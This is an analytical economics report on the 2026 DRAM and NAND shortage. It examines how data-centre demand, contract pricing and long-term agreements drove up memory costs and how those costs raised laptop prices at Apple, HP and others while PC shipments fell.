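HBM is still important. Its share of DRAM wafers was due to rise from 18% to 22% during 2026, which cuts the share left for conventional DRAM from 82% to 78%, or by about 5%. That reduction matters because TrendForce estimated in July that the whole DRAM shortfall in 2026 was only 1–2% of demand. Stockpiling and demand from AI agents could matter for the same reason, so HBM's exact contribution to the shortage can't be determined.

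HBM may well cause more of the shortage in 2027. TrendForce expected it to take 30% of wafers by the end of that year. TrendForce also expected makers to use the high profits on DDR5 as an argument in price talks, and thought HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140%.

Switching production from HBM back to DDR5 would not necessarily have helped laptop buyers. In the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce found that memory makers were allocating most of their additional supply to servers and had sharply reduced the supply of consumer DRAM, which is used in products such as televisions and routers. The change is better described as a shift to data centres than as a shift to HBM.

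### What cloud companies spend on memory

Data centres got the memory because their owners were willing to pay for it. In August 2026, TrendForce estimated that DRAM and NAND flash would make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers) in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

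Suppose that these companies spent $100 in 2025. TrendForce's percentages then give the following amounts:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | $198 | $297 |
| Memory | $93 | $202 |
| Everything else | $105 | $95 |

On these figures, memory would account for more than the entire increase in cloud companies' spending in 2027, so they would spend less than in 2026 on AI processors (excluding their memory), buildings and power equipment combined.

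Higher prices account for more than three-quarters of the increase in cloud companies' memory spending. TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027. If cloud companies bought 27% more memory at 2026 prices, their bill would rise from $93 to $118. The other $84 of the increase comes from higher prices, including the effect of buying a larger proportion of expensive HBM. At 2026 prices, memory's share would reach about 55% instead of 68%.

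The 47% for 2026 is harder to divide between price and volume, because TrendForce gives prices but no growth rate for the volume that cloud companies bought that year. Contract prices of server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise by about 270% more in 2026, to six times their mid-2025 level. It expected prices of server drives to reach four and a half times their mid-2025 level. Those are end-of-year levels, and the average for the year is lower.

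Gartner's revenue figures give a rough idea of that average, with worldwide memory sales rising from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, or 3.8 times as much. In 2024, Micron expected DRAM volume to grow by around 15% a year over the medium term and NAND volume by a little over 20%. If total volume grew by 20% in 2026, average prices were about 3.2 times as high as in 2025. At 2025 prices, the memory that cost cloud companies $93 would then have cost $29, or 22% of a smaller budget. By this estimate, higher prices account for more than half of the 47%.

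The forecast for 2027 deserves some caution. It implies that cloud companies will more than double their spending on memory, but a day earlier Gartner forecast that worldwide memory revenue would grow by only 28%. If cloud companies accounted for 40% of memory sales in 2026, all other buyers would have to spend a total of 30% less in 2027 for both forecasts to come true. That could happen if makers sold those buyers far less memory, but the two firms more likely disagree about prices.

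Some cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in, and TrendForce called the effect on their investment plans a key uncertainty. They had also begun to economise on memory. TrendForce noted in July that some systems were getting modules of 32 or 64 gigabytes instead of 96 or 128, and suggested in August that future AI chips might have less HBM.

Even so, many buyers were still paying in late November. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that server makers were by then raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts, and that servers with a lot of memory cost three times as much as before. Financial firms paid anyway because, in the words of the headline, "the compute is valuable". Servers can earn their owners money every day, which family laptops rarely do. TrendForce had noted in the summer that PC and phone makers could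 not absorb many more price increases.

### Did OpenAI reserve 40% of the world's DRAM?

Many accounts of the shortage mention the deals OpenAI made with Samsung and SK Hynix on 1 October 2025. The investment research site Contrary Research cites reports that OpenAI planned to use up to 40% of the world's DRAM, or 900,000 wafers a month, for its Stargate data centres.

The figure of 900,000 wafers a month comes from the companies, but the 40% share does not appear to. Tom's Hardware compared the 900,000 with an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that world DRAM capacity was 2.07 million wafers a month. The result is 43%, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the volume "may represent around 40%" of output.

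The companies described the figure of 900,000 wafers a month differently. OpenAI announced it as a production target for Samsung and SK Hynix, which "plan to scale up production" of advanced memory chips. SK Group announced a letter of intent on memory supply, with demand of "up to" 900,000 wafers a month. Samsung referred to projections of OpenAI's demand and planned to meet only part of it, according to Sixteen:Nine's *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025) describes the deals as "initial agreements" and the wafers as something OpenAI "could need" as Stargate expands.

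Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, said that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, The Express Tribune reported on the day of the announcement. The 40% therefore compares demand in 2029 with capacity in 2025, which the plan was meant to expand. Samsung could not have filled such an order alone in 2025, since DIGITIMES put its entire DRAM capacity at 600,000–650,000 wafers a month.

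SK Group's statement names SK Hynix as a supplier of finished HBM products. It does not support Contrary Research's description of the deals as purchases of raw, uncut wafers, which would let OpenAI decide later what kind of memory to make from them.

A letter of intent sets out what the parties plan to do and does not normally oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything. There is little documentation of what happened to these letters. An anonymous wiki page, *OpenAI – Samsung & SK Hynix Stargate LOI*, said in May 2026 that they were non-binding, committed no money or wafers, and had not yet been converted into firm orders. This is weak evidence, but it matches the language the companies used in 2025.

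The letters may still have affected the market, because other buyers who read about the 40% had a reason to order early. But the letters cannot have started the shortage. Cloud companies were already stocking up on DDR5 in the third quarter of 2025, and Hong Kong's computer shops noticed higher prices in September, before OpenAI had signed anything.

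## How memory prices are set and how fast they rose

Memory sells in three markets, and prices move at different speeds in each. Chipmakers negotiate contract prices with large buyers. Module makers and traders buy and sell chips at spot prices, and shops set retail prices. In autumn 2025, the average spot price of a common DDR5 chip quadrupled in ten weeks, according to 3DTested. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about half over the entire fourth quarter, then almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

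### Contracts, spot trading and the shop shelf

Chipmakers sell most of their output under contract to cloud companies, to makers of servers, PCs and phones, and to large module makers, which mount chips on circuit boards to make the kits sold in shops. Buyers and sellers usually agree a price for a quarter, and talks can continue well after the quarter has begun. In October 2025, some PC makers had already accepted increases of 20–25% while Samsung was holding out for more, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025). Waiting seems to have helped Samsung. Its average DRAM price rose by about 40% that quarter, while Micron's rose by only about 17% because Micron had agreed its prices earlier than the Korean makers, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).

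Some of the largest buyers used to have longer contracts whose prices changed by roughly 10% at most in each quarterly renegotiation, even when spot prices swung much further. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts* describes newer contracts with "post-settlement" pricing, which all three large makers had reportedly signed with big North American technology companies. The buyer pays an agreed price on delivery, and the two sides settle the difference from the market price at the end of the term. If a cloud company takes a module at $300 and the market price ends at $400, it owes another $100. If the market price ends at $250, the chipmaker bears the loss.

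Module makers, distributors and traders use the spot market to buy chips immediately or sell spare ones. Prices there change daily. The spot market is much smaller than the contract market, so a few large orders or a rumour can move prices.

Retail memory prices lagged behind chip prices in 2026, even though shops can change their prices overnight. The contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip reached $48 in September, according to figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. At that price, the eight chips in a 16GB module cost $384. Ken Tam's shop in Hong Kong was charging about US$190 for 16GB in August. If Tam's modules were DDR4, the gap was even wider, because the sixteen 8Gb chips in each module would cost $440 at October's price of $27.50 per chip. The 64GB kits that Burke and colleagues priced at $1,300–1,400 in September would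 have needed $1,536 worth of DDR5 chips.

Tam's modules probably contained chips bought months earlier for much less. Once such stock runs out, the shop has to replace it at a higher price or stop selling memory. Zuhair reports in *The New Memory Prices Quoted by Samsung & SK Hynix for Q2* that large customers got new quotes once a quarter, while prices for smaller buyers changed within days, which made it almost impossible for them to get memory.

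A large PC maker knows roughly what it will pay for memory over the next three months, has a promised volume, and can keep a stock of parts, while a small shop buys whatever its distributor has left. In July 2026, chipmakers were still delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers for the year, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

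### Contract prices quarter by quarter

TrendForce forecasts contract prices for each quarter and sometimes publishes the actual figure afterward. The table gives its latest figure for each quarter, as a change from the quarter before.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | Outcome: "significant increases", no percentage | No figure |
| October–December 2025 | Outcome: up 45–50% | No figure |
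| January–March 2026 | Outcome: up 93–98% | Forecast: up 55–60% |
| April–June 2026 | Forecast: up 58–63% | Forecast: up 70–75% |
| July–September 2026 | Estimate: up 13–18% | Forecast: up 10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | Forecast: up 10–15% | Forecast: up 15–20% |

TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) is the source of the wording for the third quarter of 2025, and its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) gives the outcome for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce forecast the 13–18% for the third quarter of 2026 in July. A table in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) shows that TrendForce still gave this figure on 2 October, marked as an estimate. The table prints the NAND increase for the same quarter as "18~13%", so TrendForce may have raised its NAND figure to 13–18% too.

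Each increase applies to a price that has already risen, so the changes have to be multiplied. Four of them lie between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026:

- Lower ends: 1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 = 5.0
- Upper ends: 1.50 × 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 = 5.7

This agrees with the "five to six times" that TrendForce analyst Ellie Wang gave AFP for *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*. (Adding the lower percentages instead gives 209%, or 3.1 times the old price.) Both figures come from TrendForce, so their agreement isn't independent proof. Wang was also talking about memory for PCs and phones, while the table includes servers. The price of the 16Gb DDR5 chip cited by TechRadar rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or 5.5 times the earlier price.

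Most of the rise came before the summer. By the second quarter of 2026, contract prices were 4.4 to 4.8 times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. If the forecast for the fourth quarter is right, they will end the year at 5.5 to 6.6 times that level. NAND flash prices rose less, with the three quarterly increases from January to September 2026 compounding to a factor of between 2.9 and 3.2.

TrendForce's early forecasts for the first winter were far too low. It first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised the forecast to 18–23% in late October and to 45–50% a month later, which proved correct. *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026), published on 5 January, forecast a rise of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026, which TrendForce raised to 90–95% four weeks later. A PC maker that budgeted on the first forecast for each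 quarter would have expected prices to rise by 67–81% over the two quarters, but they rose by 180–197%.

The forecast for the second quarter was steadier. At the end of March, TrendForce predicted in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) that contract prices would rise 58–63%. It repeated that forecast on 1 June, two-thirds of the way through the quarter.

### The report of 80%, 40% and 20%

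In October, Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short item from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, gave much higher figures for 2026. It estimated that DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and would rise about 20% in the fourth. It attributed the estimate to TrendForce, which had forecast a fourth-quarter rise of 10–15% less than three weeks earlier. If 80% and 40% replaced the table's figures for the second and third quarters, contract prices would have reached more than seven times their old level by the third quarter.

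According to Eastmoney, however, TrendForce was citing "multiple reports", which the item does not name. TrendForce's news service collects other people's reporting and works independently of its research team, as noted on its *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). The three figures therefore probably came from press reports collected by the news service, whereas the figures in the table come from the research team's own price surveys.

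Press reports often give the increase a chipmaker asks for, which can be higher than the one buyers accept. At the start of July, suppliers were signalling third-quarter rises of around 30%, and more for server modules (Li, 2026, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*). An industry source quoted by TrendForce's news service thought LPDDR could go up by more than 20%, but it was unclear whether customers would accept the full increase. The fourth-quarter figure of "about 20%" may also include HBM. It is close to the 15–20% rise that TrendForce expected that quarter for all DRAM contract prices together, as reported by Evertiq.

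Based on a rough comparison with revenue, price increases of 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third look too high as averages for the whole DRAM market. In the second quarter, DRAM revenue rose by 59.5% and shipments grew only modestly. HBM prices are set yearly, which would have held the average increase down. But even if HBM had made up a fifth of revenue and its price had not changed, an 80% rise in all other DRAM prices would have raised revenue by 64%, before any growth in shipments. On the same assumptions, a 40% rise in the third quarter would have raised revenue by 32%, but the actual increase was 24.5%.

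TrendForce's figure of 13–18% for price rises in the third quarter may be a little low. At that rate, shipments would have had to grow by 6–10% to raise revenue by 24.5%, and TrendForce had expected only modest growth. Barclays data, also in TechRadar, show contract prices rising by 20% for DDR5 and 24% for DDR4 in the three months before early November. Even a 25% rise in the third quarter would change the annual figure little, putting conventional DRAM at 5.5 to 6.1 times its price a year earlier.

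### The market in August 2026

By August, prices were rising much more slowly, although memory was still hard to get. Han (2026), in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*, reported on 31 July that buyers were waiting longer for deliveries and suppliers were standing firm on price, even though demand for finished devices was uneven.

Very little memory was traded on the spot market. TrendForce reported that high prices were putting buyers off and that buyers and sellers could not agree. The spot price of a common DDR4 chip rose by 0.67%, from $42.61 on 12 August to $42.90 on 18 August. At that rate, it would rise by about 9% in a quarter. Spot prices of a common type of NAND flash rose by 0.39% in a week.

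The sixteen 8Gb DDR4 chips needed for a 16GB module would have cost $686 on the spot market, and no shop could have sold many modules at that price. A chip of the same capacity cost about $26 under contract in September, so spot buyers were paying around 65% more. With so few trades, the spot price mainly reflected what the last sellers were asking and was a poor guide to what most memory cost.

Phone makers had begun to resist further increases. They had largely finished restocking and were in less of a hurry to settle, so TrendForce expected third-quarter talks to drag on (*Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, 2026). It forecast that mobile DRAM prices would rise 8–13%, less than those of conventional DRAM as a whole. Samsung had already raised its prices steeply and was now asking for smaller increases, while SK Hynix and CXMT had room for larger ones if they wanted to catch up. Money Today's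 *Mobile DRAM prices 'catching breath'* (2026) describes the same pattern and adds that the shift to HBM was still supporting prices.

PC makers also resisted price increases, mainly for storage. They had bought so many solid-state drives in the first half of the year that they were unwilling to accept another large increase, and TrendForce found suppliers becoming more flexible on price to keep selling drives. Weak demand for phones and laptops would normally have forced chipmakers to cut memory prices, but in 2026 they could use the capacity for servers instead. Contract prices of mobile DRAM therefore kept rising even as phone makers planned to build fewer phones.

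### Long-term agreements

Many cloud companies no longer faced the full quarterly increases. Several American ones had signed long-term agreements, which reserve a volume of memory for several years and limit how far its price can rise. In July, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise from then on mainly for customers who had no agreement or who wanted more memory than theirs covered.

By the end of the year, price ceilings applied to nearly half of the volume purchased, according to TrendForce's figures in Evertiq. If half of all memory is under agreements that allow a 5% increase in a quarter, and the average price rises by 12.5%, the middle of the fourth-quarter forecast, the price of the other half has to rise by 20%. If the agreements allow no increase, it has to rise by 25%.

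Even with the ceilings, cloud companies drove up prices. After closing their agreements, North American cloud companies ordered more server modules, and these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. TrendForce expected some chipmakers' server DRAM prices to rise by less than the market average because their agreements kept prices within a set range (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

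Burke and colleagues at Gamers Nexus object that the agreements lock consumers out. By their account, memory makers now have deals of three to five years that commit 50–70% of output to between five and sixteen customers. The makers' own statements, which the article quotes, vary more than that:

- Samsung had completed agreements with its five largest data-centre customers and planned to commit about 60–70% of its capacity.
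- Micron had 16 agreements, covering 20% of its DRAM and a third of its NAND flash, and expected them to bring in half or more of its revenue once complete.
- SanDisk, which makes flash storage, was committing 50% of its output for 2027 and 67% for 2028.
- Kioxia, another flash maker, was aiming for 50% in 2028.

Burke and colleagues worry most about the next slump, when shoppers would once have expected cheap memory. If data centres have already paid for most of the output, chipmakers may have much less surplus to sell off. Burke and colleagues also quote the bank JP Morgan, which thinks the agreements make it much harder for chipmakers to respond to consumer demand.

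Samsung responds that the agreements make its business more stable and help it forecast demand further ahead. It also says it will keep enough capacity for customers without them. According to Wccftech's *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight*, Samsung and SK Hynix may want to know how much memory customers will need before expanding. After the slump of 2022 and 2023, a five-year commitment from a customer makes building a new factory less risky.

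Both arguments can be right, because an agreement may help pay for a factory whose output then goes mostly to the company that signed it. Consumers would benefit if chipmakers built more capacity than they had promised to their large customers, but the agreements do not require this. Consumers are not shut out completely, since Micron says its agreements include customers in several markets, and a PC or phone maker could also sign one, although a small shop could not.

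Wccftech also suggests that the agreements might mean prices were close to their peak, since chipmakers that expected much higher prices would have little reason to lock them in. Contract prices still rose in the third quarter, but far more slowly. TechInsights expects the agreements to make large buyers less dependent on the spot market, which could make the industry's prices rise and fall less sharply.

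### Revenue and shipments

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Counterpoint put the average at $1.90 per gigabit, which implies about 42 cents a year earlier. Server modules cost about $1 per gigabit in 2018, at the height of an earlier boom.

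TrendForce's revenue figures for the same two quarters give almost the same result. The 4.5 figure is lower than the 5.0 to 5.7 in the quarterly table because Counterpoint's average includes HBM, whose price did not surge. Counterpoint figures published by GamesBeat show that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

A rough calculation can exclude HBM, whose revenue nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter. If HBM made up a quarter of DRAM revenue at the start of that year, revenue from conventional DRAM rose to about 5.6 times its earlier level. If shipments of conventional DRAM also grew by 4%, its average price rose to about 5.4 times its earlier level.

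## How dearer memory raised laptop prices

By the third quarter of 2026, conventional DRAM cost five to six times as much as a year earlier, but laptop prices had risen far less. Apple raised the starting prices of its laptops by 17–18% in June. That month, IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast that the average PC would cost 17% more in 2026 than in 2025. Laptop prices rose less than memory prices because memory is only one of a laptop's parts and PC makers were still using chips they had bought at lower prices. Some also put less memory in their machines or accepted lower profit margins.

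### Memory's share of the bill of materials

The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in a device. A laptop's retail price also covers assembly, shipping, the maker's other costs and profit, and the shop's margin.

When HP's fiscal year began in November 2025, memory and storage made up 15–18% of the bill of materials for its PCs, according to its chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill. A few months later, she estimated the share at roughly 35% for the full year, as quoted in PC Gamer's *HP warns that memory now makes up around 35% of the cost*. By the quarter ending 31 October 2026, it was close to 40%, as Ehsan reported in *HP Earnings* (2026).

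The share rose by a factor of about 2.4, but the cost of memory and storage rose more because the total also grew. Suppose the parts of a PC cost $100, including $16.50 for memory and storage. If the other parts still cost $83.50 when memory and storage reach 40% of the total, the total is $139 and memory and storage cost $56, or 3.4 times as much as before. DRAM contract prices rose much more than that. Storage prices rose less than DRAM prices, and HP was selling more expensive models, whose other parts cost more.

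TrendForce tracks the cost of a hypothetical mainstream laptop that sold for $900 in early 2025. DRAM and the solid-state drive then made up about 15% of its bill of materials. In *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (March 2026), TrendForce expected their share to pass 30% in the first quarter of 2026. Processors were also getting more expensive, and Intel had raised the prices of some cheap and older models by more than 15%. The combined share of memory, storage and the processor was expected to rise from 45% to 58%, and TrendForce calculated that the laptop's retail price would have to rise by nearly 40% to preserve everyone's margins.

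According to TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026), the processor, DRAM and drive made up 68% of the laptop's bill of materials by the third quarter, and keeping the same gross margin required a price rise of about 80%. Gross margin is the percentage of the price that remains after subtracting the product's cost. As a rough check, if the other parts still cost 55% of the original total, and that is now 32% of the new total, the bill of materials has risen by 72%. A 5% increase in the cost of the other parts would bring this to 80%, and would also explain TrendForce's March figure of "nearly 40%". TrendForce had noted early in the year that circuit boards, batteries and power chips were also getting more expensive.

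The 80% price rise is calculated rather than measured, and memory accounts for only part of it. The calculation assumes that the maker keeps the same percentage margin and so earns more dollars on each laptop.

### An example with 16GB of RAM and a 512GB drive

A hypothetical laptop that sold for $900 in October 2025 shows the difference between those two ways of keeping a margin. The eight chips in its 16GB of RAM cost $8.70 each under contract that month and $48 each in September 2026, by TechRadar's figures. The price of its drive is estimated at half that of a 1TB drive in Chee's Singapore shop checks, or about US$58 in August 2025 and US$127 a year later. Memory and storage therefore cost $128 at the start. If that was 18% of the bill of materials, the top of HP's range, all the parts cost $711.

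| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16GB of RAM | $70 | $384 |
| 512GB drive | $58 | $127 |
| All other parts (assumed unchanged) | $583 | $583 |
| **Bill of materials** | **$711** | **$1,094** |

The parts now cost $383 more. The next table shows the retail price if the maker passes on none, half or all of that increase. The last column shows what remains for assembly, shipping, the shop and everyone's profit, which was $189 in October 2025.

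| Share of the increase passed on | Retail price | Price rise | Left after paying for parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | 0% | –$194 |
| Half | $1,092 | 21% | –$2 |
| All, dollar for dollar | $1,283 | 43% | $189 |
| All, keeping the same percentage margin | $1,385 | 54% | $291 |

At September's contract prices, passing on half the increase in memory costs leaves no profit for anyone. A maker that raised this laptop's price by only 21% could not have stayed in business unless it was paying much less than those prices for its memory.

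The example is rough. A laptop maker pays less for a drive than a shopper in Singapore does, so the starting bill is too high. Many thin laptops also use LPDDR instead of DDR5. The result depends on the 18% figure too, since at 15% the parts would have cost $853, an implausibly large part of a $900 price.

The same chip prices explain why makers wanted to put less memory in their machines. Cutting the RAM from 16GB to 8GB would have saved $35 in October 2025 and $192 in September 2026.

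### Why August's prices reflected earlier chip prices

On 3 July, TrendForce said that retail notebook prices would rise across the board as higher-cost components moved through inventories. Makers had bought the chips in August's laptops months earlier, so the laptops' prices depended on what memory cost at that time.

Working backwards from September's $48 chip, using the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly increases for conventional DRAM, gives a rough idea of how much the purchase date mattered:

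| When the maker bought the RAM | Cost of 16GB | Increase since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $207 | $137 |
| April–June 2026 | $332 | $262 |
| July–September 2026 | $384 | $314 |

The price of a laptop sold in August with RAM bought in the first quarter reflected less than half of the increase in chip prices. Each laptop in the next batch could cost its maker $125 more to build, even if chip prices stopped rising the day the first one was sold.

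PC makers lengthened the delay by buying early. In the second quarter they brought purchases forward "as far as possible", according to the IDC report *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). TrendForce warned in September that these cheaper stocks would protect makers only temporarily, and that once the stocks ran out, makers would have to choose more directly between raising prices and keeping customers.

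It is less clear how much of the increase had reached shoppers by autumn. *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026) quoted Namrata Banerjee, an analyst at Gartner, as saying that higher memory and storage costs were "now fully reflected in PC pricing". HP's results make this doubtful for its own PCs. Memory's share of its costs was still rising in the quarter to October, its profit margin on PCs was shrinking, and Parkhill expected costs to keep rising, but more slowly, in the fiscal year to October 2027.

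### Apple's increases of 25 June

Apple's price rise is unusually easy to measure because the company changed the prices of models already on sale. When a new model costs more, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the shortage, because the processor, screen or amount of memory may also have changed.

| Product | Old starting price | New starting price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
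| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 16.7% |
| MacBook Air (512GB of storage) | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18.2% |
| MacBook Pro (1TB) | $1,699 | $1,999 | 17.7% |
| iPad Air (128GB) | $599 | $749 | 25.0% |

The MacBook Neo was Apple's cheapest laptop and had been on sale only since March. iPhone prices did not change that day.

Apple blamed its price increases on AI data centres' demand for memory and storage. "We have never seen a component price increase this much ..." it said in a statement quoted in Nellis and Soni's *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*. The company said it had shielded customers until then but now needed "to begin raising prices". MacRumors' *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* took "begin" as a hint that more increases might follow.

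Apple gave investors some warning in late April, when its chief executive, Tim Cook, told analysts that the company expected "significantly higher memory costs" and that the effect on its business would grow after the June quarter. Apple, which has exceptionally good relationships with its suppliers, said at the time that existing stocks had helped its profit margin, so the higher costs affected it only after a delay. *Apple loses its iron grip on pricing power* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Cook gave a plainer warning about a week before the announcement, and MacRumors quotes him as calling price increases "unavoidable". Nusca also notes that other retailers changed their prices more slowly than Apple, so some shoppers could still find the old ones for a while.

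Nusca gives the increases as 15–20% for Macs and 15–25% for iPads. The laptops in MacRumors' list fit these ranges, but some other products rose by more. The basic iPad went from $349 to $449, a rise of 29%, and the most expensive Mac Studio desktop went from $3,999 to $5,299, a rise of 33%. The two versions of the Apple TV set-top box went up by 54% and 67%. A fixed increase in the cost of chips is a much larger share of the price of a $129 box than of a $1,699 laptop.

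The MacBook Air has 16GB of RAM and a 512GB drive, like the laptop in the example, but its price rose by $200 rather than $383. Apple did not publish its component costs, but it may have paid less for its memory, still had older chips or accepted a smaller margin. Several analysts cited by Nellis and Soni said rivals might have to raise prices even more sharply because Apple's ties with suppliers had protected it from the full increase in memory prices. Ortutay reported in *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes* (2026) that Nabila Popal, an analyst at IDC, had nevertheless expected smaller increases from Apple.

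### How makers of Windows PCs responded

HP gave the most detail. In February it assumed that memory prices would roughly double within a quarter, and it planned to raise PC prices, look for cheaper suppliers and reduce the memory in some models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November it was clearer that HP would try cheaper designs, different combinations of components and more competition between suppliers before raising prices, according to Ehsan. The first result was the OmniBook 5, a laptop priced at $699.

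Putting less memory in each machine lowers its cost, but this conflicts with HP's push to sell AI PCs, which run some AI software on the computer itself and work better with plenty of memory. AI PCs made up nearly 60% of HP's shipments in the quarter to October.

HP earned more revenue from far fewer PCs. The table's figures for the quarter to July come from CRN's *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On* and Print in the Channel's *HP Inc. releases Q3 Results*. Those for the quarter to October come from Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). Revenue per PC is calculated from the two columns before it.

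| HP's PC division, quarter to | Revenue | PCs shipped | Revenue per PC | Operating margin (year earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2026 | +18% | –16% | +40% | 4.6% (5.4%) |
| 31 October 2026 | +14% | –29% | +61% | 3.0% (5.8%) |

The 61% rise in HP's revenue per PC overstates how much the price of a typical PC rose, because customers were buying more expensive models and the division's revenue includes products such as monitors, which don't count as PC shipments. Futurum's *HP Q3 FY 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in the July quarter to price rises, the shift to more expensive models and strong sales to businesses. In the October quarter, revenue per PC rose by about 71% for business machines and 35% for consumer ones.

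Print in the Channel concludes from the lower margin in the July quarter that price rises did not completely cover HP's higher costs. But the division's operating profit was about $540 million, almost the same as a year earlier, on 16% fewer PCs. Passing on costs dollar for dollar would produce roughly this result, because the same profit is a smaller percentage of a higher price. In the October quarter, profit fell from about $600 million to $350 million, and profit per PC fell by about a sixth. By then HP was either absorbing some of the cost or losing profit elsewhere in the division. It was also planning more promotions, because retailers had reported slower sales and had stock to clear.

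Lenovo warned its resellers in February that prices would rise, according to Channel Dive. By late summer, both Dell and Lenovo had raised prices, according to a Reuters story cited by SiliconANGLE. In May, however, Dell had launched a new XPS 13 at $699 to compete with the MacBook Neo, which cost $599 until Apple raised it to the same price in June.

That competition kept some cheap laptops on the market. In *PC shipments plunged in early 2026*, Windows Central expected Asus, HP and others to use Intel's Wildcat Lake processors, which Intel designed for affordable PCs.

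In February, Gartner (2026) advised PC makers to protect their profits instead of chasing the most price-sensitive customers, and to be prepared to sell fewer machines. Banerjee's account of the third quarter suggests that many did this by reserving scarce components for expensive configurations and offering fewer cheap PCs. A shopper with a fixed budget could therefore lose out even if no model went up in price, because the model they wanted was no longer sold.

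### PC shipments and average prices

PC shipments fell a little in the second quarter of 2026 and then plunged in the third. IDC first put the second-quarter decline at 4.9% and later revised it to 3.8%, in IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Three research firms estimated the fall in the third quarter:

| Firm | PCs shipped, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | 62.7 million | –20.1% |
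| Omdia | 58.1 million | –21.2% |
| Gartner | 55.4 million | –22.4% |

The firms count slightly different things, so their totals differ by several million, but they agree closely on the size of the fall. Omdia's numbers are from *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026). In June, IDC had expected the annual decline to reach 20% only in the fourth quarter.

According to Gartner, HP's shipments fell most among the large makers, by 30.9%, followed by Dell's at 25.4% and Lenovo's at 22.4%. Asus's fell by 13.0% and Acer's by 11.2%. Apple's fell by only 7.1% in the first full quarter after it raised prices. The higher prices may still have reduced its sales, because its shipments had grown by 10.1% in the second quarter, according to IDC. Some of that growth, though, came from the launch of the MacBook Neo.

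For average prices, IDC's annual forecasts give the best worldwide guide. Its 17% increase for 2026 appeared in early June, and another IDC forecast put the figure at 18.3%. In dollars, the average was probably a little over $1,000. Ubrani and Reith (2026) forecast in March that the PC market would be worth $274 billion in 2026, and dividing that by the 263 million machines in a later IDC forecast gives about $1,040. (Singapore's ordinary laptops, at 26% more in the second quarter, had risen faster than the worldwide average.)

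An average price also rises when manufacturers stop making cheap machines, even if the remaining models cost the same. IDC's 17% therefore reflects both higher prices and a shift towards expensive PCs, whereas Apple's 17–18% is an increase on the same laptops. The two figures are similar largely by coincidence.

PC shipments normally rise from the second quarter to the third, but in 2026 they fell by 9.1%, partly because of higher prices and partly because manufacturers and distributors had shipped many PCs early to get ahead of the increases. Gartner called the 4% growth in the first quarter "artificially inflated" and attributed it to stocking rather than real demand. IDC said distributors spent the third quarter selling PCs that had arrived in the second.

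Adding up the quarters removes most of this effect, because a PC that a distributor bought in May instead of August still counts once. By IDC's figures, makers shipped about 216 million PCs in the first nine months of 2025 and 200 million in the same months of 2026, a fall of 7.6%. The 20% fall in the third quarter alone therefore greatly overstates the decline. But the 7.6% figure may understate the drop in purchases by users, since some of the PCs shipped in 2026 were still unsold.

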